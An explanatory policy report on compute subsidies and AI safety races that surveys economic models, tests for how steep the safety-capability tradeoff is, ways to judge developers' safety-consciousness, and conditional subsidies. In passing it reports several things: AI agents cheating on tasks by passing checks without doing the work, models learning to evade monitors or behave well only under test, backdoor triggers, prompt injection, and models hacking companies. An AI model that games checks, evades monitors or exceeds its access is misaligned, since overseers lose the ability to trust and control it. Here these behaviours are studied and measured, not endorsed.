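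Governments often subsidise domestic companies to help them catch up with foreign leaders, as Britain's Sovereign AI hopes to do for its startups. Under the model, catching up would make the race more dangerous if the tradeoff is steep. Britain's current awards are too small to test this, but a programme large enough to create a new competitor at the frontier could.

Developers can differ in how much they care about safety as well as in productivity. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the more safety-conscious developer does not always help.

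### What the model leaves out

Jensen and colleagues tested their claims on a finite set of parameter values, concentrating on those they thought most likely. They solved each case by computer and accepted a claim if it held in all of them. This does not prove the claims for all parameter values, and they call the results "robust observations about the model's behavior" rather than strict mathematical results. The scaling formula is exact, so the threshold for a general price cut has firmer support than the findings about unequal developers.

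In the model, a developer can cut its spending almost to nothing but cannot leave the race, and no new developer can join when compute becomes cheaper. In practice, a general price cut might attract new competitors, and a large subsidy to one company might persuade others to give up. The analysis also focuses on races between two developers, and the effects can change when there are more.

The model assumes that developers know each other's productivity and beliefs, and that the government knows these too and can set a different price for each developer. A real government would be less certain which developer was ahead, and its estimate of θ would be even worse. Because the right recipient depends on θ, an official who misjudged the tradeoff could choose the wrong one.

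Compute is the model's only input. Jensen and colleagues chose it partly because, when prices change, a developer can add computing capacity more easily than researchers. But data and skilled people also limit progress. If safety research is short of researchers, cheaper compute will go mainly into performance. The model's developers can also buy as much compute as they want at the going price. But when chips are scarce, a subsidy to one developer can leave fewer for the others or raise the price they pay, and some of the public money ends up with the chipmaker.

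The payoff doesn't include any reward from customers for being safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market with such a reward. Companies that buy access to an AI model bear some of the costs when it fails, so they pay more for a safer one, which gives the provider a reason to invest in safety even without a subsidy. Competition among these customers generally increases that investment. The analysis fits ordinary faults well, such as a customer-service system giving wrong answers, but it applies less well to a catastrophe whose victims are mostly not customers.

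Finally, the race happens all at once, with each developer making one choice, so safety research cannot accumulate and a laggard cannot catch up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race that takes place over months. Three developers start with systems that can automate machine learning engineering and race to build one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a developer that reaches that goal sooner has had less time to learn. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 percent.

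Gan examines what happens when safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, but does not vary the price of compute. If developers kept the same pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 63 percent. Instead, they increase capability research from 50 percent to 61 percent of total compute, and the probability falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the benefit. Requiring every developer to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety instead of 5 percent also increases capability research, to 75 percent of compute, and the probability of catastrophe is still 54 percent.

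The 75 percent is again an assumed input, and the developers in Gan's model keep the same split throughout the race. Even so, the results suggest that the single-period model misses a drawback of cheap compute. If some safety knowledge takes time to acquire no matter how much developers spend, compute that shortens the race reduces safety even when the tradeoff within each system is mild.

### How steep the tradeoff is

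The effect of a price cut depends on whether θ is above or below α/β, and nobody has measured these parameters for a leading developer's systems. It is easier to estimate how fast a developer must increase safety compute to keep its odds of safety constant. In the model, safety compute must grow in proportion to x^(θβ/α). If that exponent is below 1, a growing developer can stay equally safe while spending a shrinking share on safety. If it is above 1, the share must grow. The exponent equals 1 when θ = α/β, the same threshold as for a price cut.

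The closest measurements are in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), which estimates the compute needed to bring models of different sizes up to a fixed safety standard. Canale reanalysed data on adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and train it on the attacks that worked. The models were text classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and the standard was that at most 10 percent of attacks succeed. The compute needed grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95 percent interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much defence compute. All the models had been trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute grew in proportion to size. Defence compute therefore fell from about 0.3 percent of training compute for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest.

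Canale then ran new training on Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting stated dispositions such as a desire for power. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, the exponent was 0.89, or 0.83 with extra runs on the largest model, but the uncertainty was too wide to tell whether it was above or below 1.

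Most of these estimates put θ below the threshold, which would make cheaper compute good for safety, but there are several reasons not to rely on them. The exponents tended to rise with model size. Canale's exploratory estimates at 72 billion parameters are about 1.15 for false answers and 0.99 for stated dispositions, both with wide ranges. Canale also proves that when several risks grow at different fixed rates, a trend fitted to small models underestimates the trend for large ones, because the fastest-growing risk gradually dominates. The Qwen2.5 estimates, unlike the classifier estimate, count only the compute used to correct a known fault and leave out the work of finding it.

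That omission matters most for hidden faults. Canale planted a secret trigger in five models of different sizes that made them respond with a hostile phrase. When the trainer knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the behaviour at every size, but without that knowledge, 4,096 examples removed it at only one of the five sizes. An exponent of 0.5 for visible faults is therefore little help in estimating the cost of dealing with a fault nobody has found.

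Attackers use compute too, as Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, the source of the classifier data. In their experiments, five rounds of adversarial training cut the success rate of attacks from above 90 percent to below 20 percent on several tasks. But at every model size they studied, attacks succeeded more often when attacker and defender both doubled their compute. A general price cut helps both sides, whereas a subsidy restricted to developers would not directly help attackers. The attackers' advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually overtake them.

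Making a model larger does not consistently protect it from attack. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that larger models were more vulnerable in most of the open model families it covers. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much compute a successful attack takes and finds that larger models strongly deter compute-intensive attacks but give minimal protection against low-compute attacks that reuse a standard prompt. *aiXamine* (2026) compares models of different sizes trained the same way, and models of the same design trained differently, and concludes that training method matters more than size. A developer's methods may therefore matter as much as its compute in determining how steep a tradeoff it faces.

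Safety tests can also make the tradeoff look milder than it is. *Safetywashing* (2024) shows that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability and training compute. A researcher using such a benchmark could conclude that θ was negative when the scores were measuring the model's capability.

There is some evidence that θ could be high for the most advanced systems. Developers may come to rely on weaker, trusted AI systems to supervise stronger, untrusted ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models this supervision as games between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent. When the opponent was rated 400 points higher on an Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, the overseer succeeded about 52 percent of the time in a debate, 10 percent when looking for hidden flaws in code and 9 percent in a war game. Success rates fell further as the supervised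 systems became stronger. If safety depends on this kind of supervision, each advance in performance makes the next one harder to check.

The other side of the threshold, α/β, depends on how much a developer can improve safety with compute. In the paper on compute allocation, Gan notes that extra safety compute helps relatively little when much of the progress in safety happens without it. That would make α low and the threshold easy to reach.

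Compute can also improve safety after training. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that many kinds of attack on OpenAI's reasoning models almost always failed when the models thought for longer before answering. But *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that longer reasoning made models easier to attack when the attacker could see the reasoning. Extra compute can therefore raise or lower safety, depending on how the developer deploys the model.

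AI systems that do research could raise α by letting developers turn compute directly into safety work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set teams of five AI agents to work on ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed training methods, tested each for about half an hour on a single chip and built on the best results for up to 48 hours. On the seven problems for which experienced researchers had contributed ideas, the agents took about six hours on average to beat the best human method. Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

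The comparison favoured the agents, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. All ten problems also had good tests, which many of the hardest safety problems lack. Even so, subsidised compute could replace scarce researchers in this sort of work. But automated research can also improve performance, which would raise β along with α. In the model, cheaper compute becomes safer only if automation helps safety research more than it helps capability research.

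## What counts as a safety-conscious developer

"Safety-conscious" can mean at least four things. A developer may believe that safety is hard to achieve. It may expect to lose more in a disaster than its rivals expect to. It may value safety for its own sake, even when safety does not help it win. Or it may have a record of safe conduct, whatever it believes. A developer can fit some of these descriptions and not others.

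Jensen and colleagues use their model of compute prices to analyse beliefs about difficulty and the expected cost of a disaster. They briefly mention developers that care only about safety. The model cannot include a record of conduct, because its developers choose only once and so have no past behaviour.

### Believing that safety is hard

Two developers can be equally good at safety work and disagree about how much that work achieves. The one that overestimates the effect of its safety work buys less compute for that work, because it thinks it is already safe. Jensen and colleagues treat the more worried developer as the safety-conscious one, and ask which of the two a government should help if it can halve the price of compute for only one.

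When only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, helping the more worried developer is safer if the two developers disagree enough about how hard safety is. A developer that thinks safety is trivially easy does almost no safety work, so anything that improves its chance of winning makes a disaster more likely. When the disagreement is moderate, helping the less worried developer can be safer.

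The model's formulas suggest why a moderate difference in how realistically developers judge safety work has so little effect. In a simple case, safety improves with the square root of safety compute, the risks are small, and performance and the chances of winning stay fixed. A developer that thinks safety work is eight times as productive as it really is will then buy about a quarter as much safety compute as a realistic one. Its true odds of avoiding a disaster will be about half as good, for example 10 to 1 (91 percent) instead of 20 to 1 (95 percent). In this example, the eightfold error lowers the chance of avoiding a disaster by only about four percentage points, and the developers' reactions to each other can easily matter more than that.

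The comparison is also only between two recipients, so subsidising the better one may still be worse than giving no subsidy. Jensen and colleagues warn that helping a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival often reduces safety. They also find that the result does not hold when either developer can cause a disaster. This is probably because an overconfident developer then remains dangerous even if it loses the race.

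Among real developers, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both declared that the most advanced American models are dangerous and need independent testing before release, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at both companies and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, says in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) that many people at OpenAI have not taken in what is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it well. Even so, neither company resembles a developer that thinks safety is trivially easy. If their statements reflect what they believe, a race between the two falls in the range where the model does not clearly support helping the more worried one.

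### Expecting a disaster to cost more

A developer may also be careful because it has more to lose. In the model, this loss is in addition to the lost prize, and it could include lives, reputation or an existing business. A company with profitable products to protect might therefore be careful without any unusual concern for the public.

Jensen and colleagues find that, under many parameter values, subsidising the developer that fears disaster less is better for safety than subsidising the one that fears it more. This is because the two react differently to falling behind. If the more fearful developer gets the subsidy, its rival falls behind and cuts corners to catch up. If the rival gets it, the rival has a lead to protect and less need to take risks, while the more fearful developer will not give up much safety even when it is behind.

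We can illustrate this with the introduction's example of developers A and B, in which a careful developer is 95 percent safe. Suppose now that in a disaster A would lose the prize and something else worth as much, while B would lose only the prize. The government again has 50 units to give away. The table shows aggregate safety under two assumptions about how dangerous it is to cut corners.

| Who gets the free units | Cutting corners is 80% safe | Cutting corners is 70% safe |
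|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 76% | 90% |
| A, which fears disaster more | 76% | 67% |
| B, which fears disaster less | 90% | 90% |

A is careful in all six cases because it has so much to lose, so the result depends on B. B cuts corners under both assumptions when A gets the units, but does better by being careful when it gets them itself. In the bottom right case, A would stay careful even if its loss from a disaster were only about 6 percent of the prize.

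The example is simpler than the model because A can't put its free units into safety. In the model it can, but Jensen and colleagues note that this extra safety work may not make up for the safety work its rival skips.

The results depend on the model's parameters. In one case, one developer expects a disaster to do twice as much harm as the other expects, and it is better to help the less fearful developer however steep the tradeoff between safety and performance is. If safety work is ten times as productive as in that case and performance work is half as productive, it becomes better to help the more fearful developer where the tradeoff is steep.

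When either developer can cause a disaster and the tradeoff is slight, helping the more fearful developer is the worse choice. When the tradeoff is steeper, helping that developer is better only under some combination of these conditions: safety work is productive, performance work is not, safety responds weakly to extra compute, performance responds strongly, and compute is expensive. The pattern is similar when only the winner can cause a disaster, except that in one additional case helping the more fearful developer is better even with a tradeoff close to zero.

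So even an official who knew which developer feared disaster more would not know which one to help. A government would also find it hard to act on the finding, because if it openly paid the less careful developer, every developer would have a reason to look careless.

### Valuing safety for its own sake

These results assume that developers want performance and care about safety only because a disaster would harm them. Jensen and colleagues note that a developer that cared purely about safety would be an exception. It could use cheap compute to do more safety research without improving its performance, so its rival would not fall behind and would have no new reason to neglect safety.

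But a developer that cares only about safety might still want to win. Suppose that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that A would be 95 percent safe and B 80 percent. If A's chance of winning rises by one percentage point at B's expense, aggregate safety rises by 0.15 points. A would then have a reason to build a more capable system for safety alone, and B would face the same pressure as before. The exception reliably holds only for an organisation that will stay out of the race, such as the university researchers who receive alignment grants.

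Anthropic's staff describe a motive of this kind. Coxon told followers on X that the company's people believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves despite the risk. According to TheWrap, Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising advanced systems, wrote that developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing less responsible rivals. Evan Hubinger, another research lead there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent.

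If these accounts are right, people at Anthropic believe that safety is hard and that a disaster would be terrible, and many of them may value safety for its own sake. The company races anyway, so sincere concern about safety is weak evidence that a developer will use extra compute to slow down or do more safety work.

### What an official could check

Officials cannot observe a developer's beliefs or values directly, so they need signs that a careless developer could not easily copy. These signs should also predict how the developer will behave after it receives the compute. Published commitments, measured model behaviour, safety spending and restraint that puts the developer at a disadvantage each have some value, but none of them reliably meets both requirements.

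Published commitments are the easiest sign of safety-consciousness to imitate, because they take little effort to write, and companies can withdraw them. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. The companies may have been sincere when they adopted the bans, but a subsidy awarded on the basis of those bans would have continued after they were reversed.

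Competition can also weaken safety commitments. The newsletter *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes a cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development and faster development encourages companies to loosen them further. If a subsidy intensifies the race, it could weaken the commitments that qualified a company for support.

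A company can also follow the exact wording of its commitments without being careful about safety. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major models, then resigned in October 2026 because he thought the industry was not being careful enough. He blamed culture more than specific rules. Commenting on the resignation in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz argues that a determined company can game any rules. An official reading OpenAI's reports could not easily have known what their lead writer thought of the company.

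An official could use an outside assessment instead. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, graded nine companies in six areas, using public data and information from the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company got an A in any area, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. xAI (now SpaceXAI), DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

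Rankings like this can change faster than a government could build a supercomputer. Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition, and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. The rankings also depend on a view of what safety is, and a government that adopted the index as its test would be taking a side in a dispute over that view. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Mistral thinks the businesses that run such models should build in the controls they need.

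Measurements of how models behave are harder to fake than promises. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by passing a check without doing the work. For each of 20 models, the tracker gives the average share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. The table combines these figures with those in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

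| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

One of Google's models cheated nearly eight times as often as another. An official who judged Google by Gemini 4 Neon would place it close to Anthropic, but one who used Gemini 3.8 Flash would place it below xAI. The government would have to decide whether to judge a company by its newest model, its most widely used model or its worst one.

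The answer also depends on the test. Gray Swan also measures resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts only 2.3 and 2.5 percent of the time. Google can therefore rank first or last in the table, depending on which model and which weakness an official looks at.

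Even two tests of cheating can rank the same model differently. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least on CheatBench, the Center for AI Safety's test, at 11 percent of the time, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39 percent. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the same Claude model came sixth on Gray Swan's test, behind four OpenAI models and Claude Fable 5.2. The two tests use different tasks and cover different sets of models, so both results can be correct.

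Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but a developer could still train a model to behave well whenever it seems to be under test. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training can inadvertently teach models to evade their monitors. If compute subsidies depended on a test, developers would have a stronger motive to pass it, and scores could improve more than behaviour. Such tests also cover only finished models, not how fast a company intends to build the next one or how carefully it runs its experiments.

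Safety spending can mislead as a criterion, although it looks more objective because an auditor could in principle count the chips used for it. A developer can relabel capability research as safety research when there is money in doing so, and in the compute model, safety can fall even as spending on it rises.

Funding outside safety work may give a developer influence over the experts who assess it. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* claims that Anthropic's leaders built most of the organisations that work on AI safety and are roughly their only source of funds. It argues that this discourages researchers from criticising the company, for fear of losing grants or jobs. The claim comes from a critic of Anthropic and is probably too sweeping, but if it is even partly right, a government would have trouble finding expert advisers with no stake in which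 developers qualify. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their shares, so the problem could grow.

Restraint that sacrifices money or a lead should be the best of the four signs, because a careless developer would be reluctant to show it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes several examples listed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners working on cyberdefence until it made them generally available in June. Amodei thinks the company probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Its filters against biological weapons also block so much legitimate research that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive.

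Other motives can produce the same behaviour. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic made substantial sacrifices for the items on Amodei's list but thinks that other legitimate considerations compelled it to act in several cases. Restraint can also be good publicity. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were presenting themselves as cautious market leaders at a time when they needed fresh capital. Restraint is also no longer unusual. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and, in September 2026, halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' concerns.

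A large subsidy would make delaying a model a less reliable sign that a developer is safety-conscious. A careless developer may be unwilling to delay a model by six weeks for nothing, but it might do so for several billion dollars' worth of compute and then rush the next model. Larger subsidies would give such developers reason to show more restraint until they qualified.

A long record of safe conduct might be harder to imitate than a single act, but none of the leading companies has a clean record. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents that companies disclosed between July and September 2026. An OpenAI system broke into the AI startup Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta's Muse hacked another company during a test, and Google's Gemini had hacked three companies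 in May.

Simply counting these incidents would be misleading, because a company that searches its records carefully will find more to report. Anthropic announced its three after its own review, while Google disclosed its three after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. A programme that turned away developers with reported incidents would give them a reason not to search their records.

### The dispute over Anthropic

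By most of these signs, Anthropic has the strongest claim among the leading companies to being safety-conscious, though its claim has also drawn the most prominent attacks.

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that said "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build AI that can improve itself, even though the company itself warns that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of weakening its own safety pledges and says the company has "lobbied for self-serving regulation". More than 1,000 people signed the statement, including Nobel and Turing laureates.

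The number of signatures does not measure how unsafe Anthropic is, because the signers may disagree about what a safe company would do. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, they included supporters of faster AI progress, people who want to slow it down, and a co-founder of the rival developer xAI.

The charges have some support. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages risk, and removed a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate. In September, Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions. In its prospectus, Anthropic described using each Claude model to build the next as a possible competitive advantage. In November the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice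 as fast as a year earlier.

The charge about regulation is harder to judge. A leaked draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress would have overridden parts of state AI law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes a defence of the draft by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino argued that Congress should override state law only in exchange for a very strong national standard, and promised to revise the wording to leave states a larger role. Mowshowitz thought the draft fell well short of that standard. But the bill was also meant to let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model, which a company interested only in avoiding regulation would be unlikely to propose.

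Amodei answered a similar list of criticisms from Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI safety. In his reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei admitted some mistakes, defended the change to the scaling policy as necessary for flexibility, and described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top". The company tries to show that developers can build AI responsibly, so that others have to do the same, and Amodei thinks this works far better from the frontier. The argument may be right, but it also gives Anthropic a safety reason to keep up with the fastest developer, which is the behaviour that puts pressure on rivals in the compute model.

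On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei said it would last longer if safety progress was not good enough by January. He considers six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, moved technical staff to safety and security work, and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

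The delay is stronger evidence than a promise, because Anthropic gave up time in a close race. But it may not have lost money, since its shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading can have many causes, but if investors do reward a delay, a careless company also has a reason to announce one.

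The February revision and the November delay are conflicting evidence of how safety-conscious Anthropic is. An admirer could argue that Anthropic dropped a rigid rule but still paused when it judged a pause useful. A critic could reply that a company that pauses at its own discretion can also resume whenever it chooses. The critic's point matters more to a government choosing whom to subsidise. If officials had chosen Anthropic in 2025 because of its pause commitment, that commitment would have been gone within a year or so.

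The statement is consistent with the Future of Life Institute's index, because Anthropic can be the most careful of nine companies, with a C+, and still not be safe. The Center for AI Safety has published evidence on each side, including a benchmark on which a Claude model cheated far less than any other model tested. A government that subsidises whichever company ranks first will always find a recipient, even if every company performs poorly, whereas one that requires a fixed standard might find that no company qualifies.

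Officials' own views would also affect which developers they chose. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused an Anthropic co-founder of using fear to capture regulators. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the company's leaders were sincere. Anthropic later refused to drop some restrictions on how the Defense Department could use its models, and the dispute went to court. Amodei counts that stand among the company's costly acts of restraint, but the administration that would have awarded an American subsidy opposed it.

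## Subsidies that depend on safety work

A developer that receives cheap compute without conditions can use it for capability work instead of safety work. Jensen and colleagues call this a moral hazard problem, which would remain even if the government knew everything about the developer. Conditions on the subsidy can limit how the developer uses the compute.

### Why a condition can help

Jensen's *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* summarises further work with Trager and Emery-Xu on a race like the one in their compute-price model. They compared three policies. A government could discount only the compute used for safety. It could have an auditor examine each developer's spending plans, and discount all of a developer's compute if the plans meet a safety target. Or it could offer no discount and penalise developers that miss the target. Jensen reports that, roughly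 speaking, all three improve safety more than an unconditional subsidy does, and that the two with a safety target can be significantly more effective than the safety-only discount, both in cost and in safety gained.

The earlier example of two identical developers at θ = 1.5 shows how this can happen. Either developer can cause a disaster, and each is 90 percent safe to begin with. The table shows the equilibrium when each policy applies to both developers. Compute is relative to the amount each developer uses without a policy, and public cost is relative to the value of the prize.

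| Policy | Safety compute | Capability compute | Both safe | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| 50% off all compute | 2.1 | 1.8 | 79.9% | 0.16 |
| 70% off safety compute only | 2.7 | 1.4 | 84.9% | 0.16 |
| 50% off all compute if 95% safe | 3.2 | 0.8 | 90.3% | 0.16 |
| Fine if less than 95% safe | 1.5 | 0.5 | 90.3% | 0 |

The three subsidies cost the same but have very different effects. The unconditional discount slightly lowers safety. The safety-only discount raises it, but developers also increase their capability compute by 38 percent, because winning is worth more to them when they are less likely to lose the prize in a disaster. The target prevents this increase because a developer that wants a more capable system must also buy enough safety compute to stay at 95 percent. This makes capability more expensive even though every chip is half price.

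The fine achieves the same safety as the conditional discount at no public cost. In this example, a fine worth 4 percent of the prize is enough to make both developers comply if the auditor catches every violation. Both are better off than without the policy, because each still has an even chance of winning and a disaster is less likely. Each developer's expected payoff after paying for compute rises from 23 to 32 percent of the prize. Jensen argues more generally that developers caught in a prisoner's dilemma may welcome even severe penalties that stop their rivals from cutting corners.

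A target can also be too strict. If the government offers the same 50 percent discount but requires 99 percent safety, both developers turn the subsidy down, and aggregate safety stays at 81 percent. This happens because, if both met the target, either could gain by giving up the discount and building a more capable system than its rival.

Jensen distinguishes a conditional subsidy from help for a developer that the government considers unusually safe. A developer qualifies only if it will meet the target after it receives the subsidy, so it cannot qualify on its past record and then become less safe. The offer is also open to its rivals, which gives them a reason to become safer instead of neglecting safety to keep up with a favoured competitor.

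### Paying for inputs, audits and results

To pay for inputs, an official needs to know how much compute a developer used and whether the work was really safety research. Paying for passing an audit requires an estimate of how safe the developer will be, including the effect of the capability it plans to build. This estimate is much harder to make, but it comes closer to measuring what the government wants to buy.

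In the model, the auditor can calculate a developer's safety from its spending plans because it knows θ and the productivity of safety research. A real auditor would know neither, and a developer could change its plans after the audit. The government could provide the subsidy in instalments and audit again before each one, but it could not recover compute that the developer had already used to build a riskier system.

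A third approach is to pay for measured results. In *Safe AI Made in the EU*, Rehse, Valet and Walter (2024) propose that the European Union set safety milestones for AI models and pay a fixed reward to the first developer to reach each one. One milestone might require a certain level of factual accuracy when a user asks for accurate answers. Other developers could then compete for the next milestone. Unlike research grants, which fund work whether or not it succeeds, these rewards would go only to developers that succeed, by whatever method they chose.

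This removes the need to classify a developer's spending, but the government has to choose a good measure. Rehse and colleagues give the example of a test that counts forbidden keywords, which a developer could pass by training its model to avoid those words, even if the model still produced unsafe content. They suggest using adversarial testers, who try to make the model misbehave, and also measuring usefulness, because a model that produces nothing would pass any safety test. A developer would then have to compete on both measures, so some of the reward would in effect pay for capability.

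Setting the size of the reward is also difficult, because developers have a reason to exaggerate how much they need. Rehse and colleagues would ask a random sample of entrants for the smallest reward that would make them compete and how much they would pay for advanced chips. The programme would then offer each entrant chips at the price named by others who had asked for a similar reward. An entrant that exaggerated its needs would probably be grouped with companies planning bigger projects and offered chips at a price too high to be attractive. The method fails if entrants collude or do not understand it.

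A government can most easily pay for results when failures are frequent and visible, as factual errors are. It cannot wait to see whether a developer causes a catastrophe before paying for efforts to prevent one. For the worst risks, it would have to rely on an audit or on tests of related behaviour, with the weaknesses already seen in the tests of cheating.

### Rewards and penalties in a race

In the two-developer example, the fine works as well as the conditional subsidy and costs nothing. One reason for a government to use a subsidy anyway is that a penalty can do harm if the risk turns out to be low (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*).

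In Han and colleagues' model, developers race over many rounds towards a large prize. A safe developer pays a small cost each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer skips the precautions and moves at a higher speed, v, but has a probability p of a disaster that destroys everything it has gained. Developers tend to copy others that are doing well rather than calculate an equilibrium, and the model is used to work out how common each strategy becomes.

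Two safe developers split the prize. Two unsafe developers also split it, but they finish v times as fast and each loses its gains with probability p. When the prize is large, developers as a group therefore do better by being safe if p is greater than 1 − 1/v, but safety spreads by imitation only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3v), because an unsafe developer always beats a safe one and takes the whole prize.

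If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, developers choose safety without any help. Below 33 percent, the group does better by taking the risk. Between the two, developers face a dilemma because everyone would gain from safety but unsafe developers still take over.

Han and colleagues then let safe developers slow down unsafe rivals, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to share technology. Safe developers could also speed each other up by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action slows the developer that takes it. In the dilemma range, penalties usually reduce unsafe behaviour at least as much as rewards do, and they can work even when they slow the punisher as much as its target.

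Rewards have to be more efficient. If v is 1.5 and a developer gives up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 to another's, safe developers that give rewards gain the advantage over unsafe ones once p exceeds about 44 percent. For safe developers that give no rewards, the threshold is 78 percent. A reward has no such effect if the giver loses as much speed as the recipient gains. Developers that give rewards also stay rare, because a safe developer can accept rewards without giving any.

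The case for rewards is strongest when the risk is below the dilemma range. Fast development is better for the group there, and rewards leave that outcome unchanged. Effective penalties can still suppress it. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when the level of risk is unknown, and that penalties may be better when a regulator knows early that the risk is high.

Jensen and colleagues cite Han and colleagues' work as an analysis of government taxes and subsidies, but in its model developers reward and punish each other. Public subsidies would avoid one problem the work identifies, that developers fall behind when they help competitors, because taxpayers would pay for the help instead. Han and colleagues leave incentives from institutions to future research.

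Two other assumptions in the model favour rewards. The first is that safe developers never cause a disaster, however fast they move, so speeding them up is harmless. It would not be harmless if safety and performance traded off steeply. The second is that a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. If it could also harm the public, risk-taking would be justified in fewer cases, and a government would have less reason to worry about over-regulation.

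### Proposals to use the tax system

Several American proposals would pay for safety work through the tax system. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Republicans in Congress to include one in a 2025 budget package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). The group's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a 25 percent credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on this research than in the previous year, publish the findings with any sensitive details removed, and maintain a publicly available policy for managing risk as its models improve. The credit would expire after ten years.

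The proposal mainly subsidises research rather than safety results. To qualify, a developer must also write a policy, but it can do so without reaching any particular level of safety. The eight qualifying research areas include alignment and protection against attacks, but also data privacy and collaboration between people and AI. A developer could therefore earn the credit for work that does little to prevent a catastrophe, including work it might need to do anyway to sell its products.

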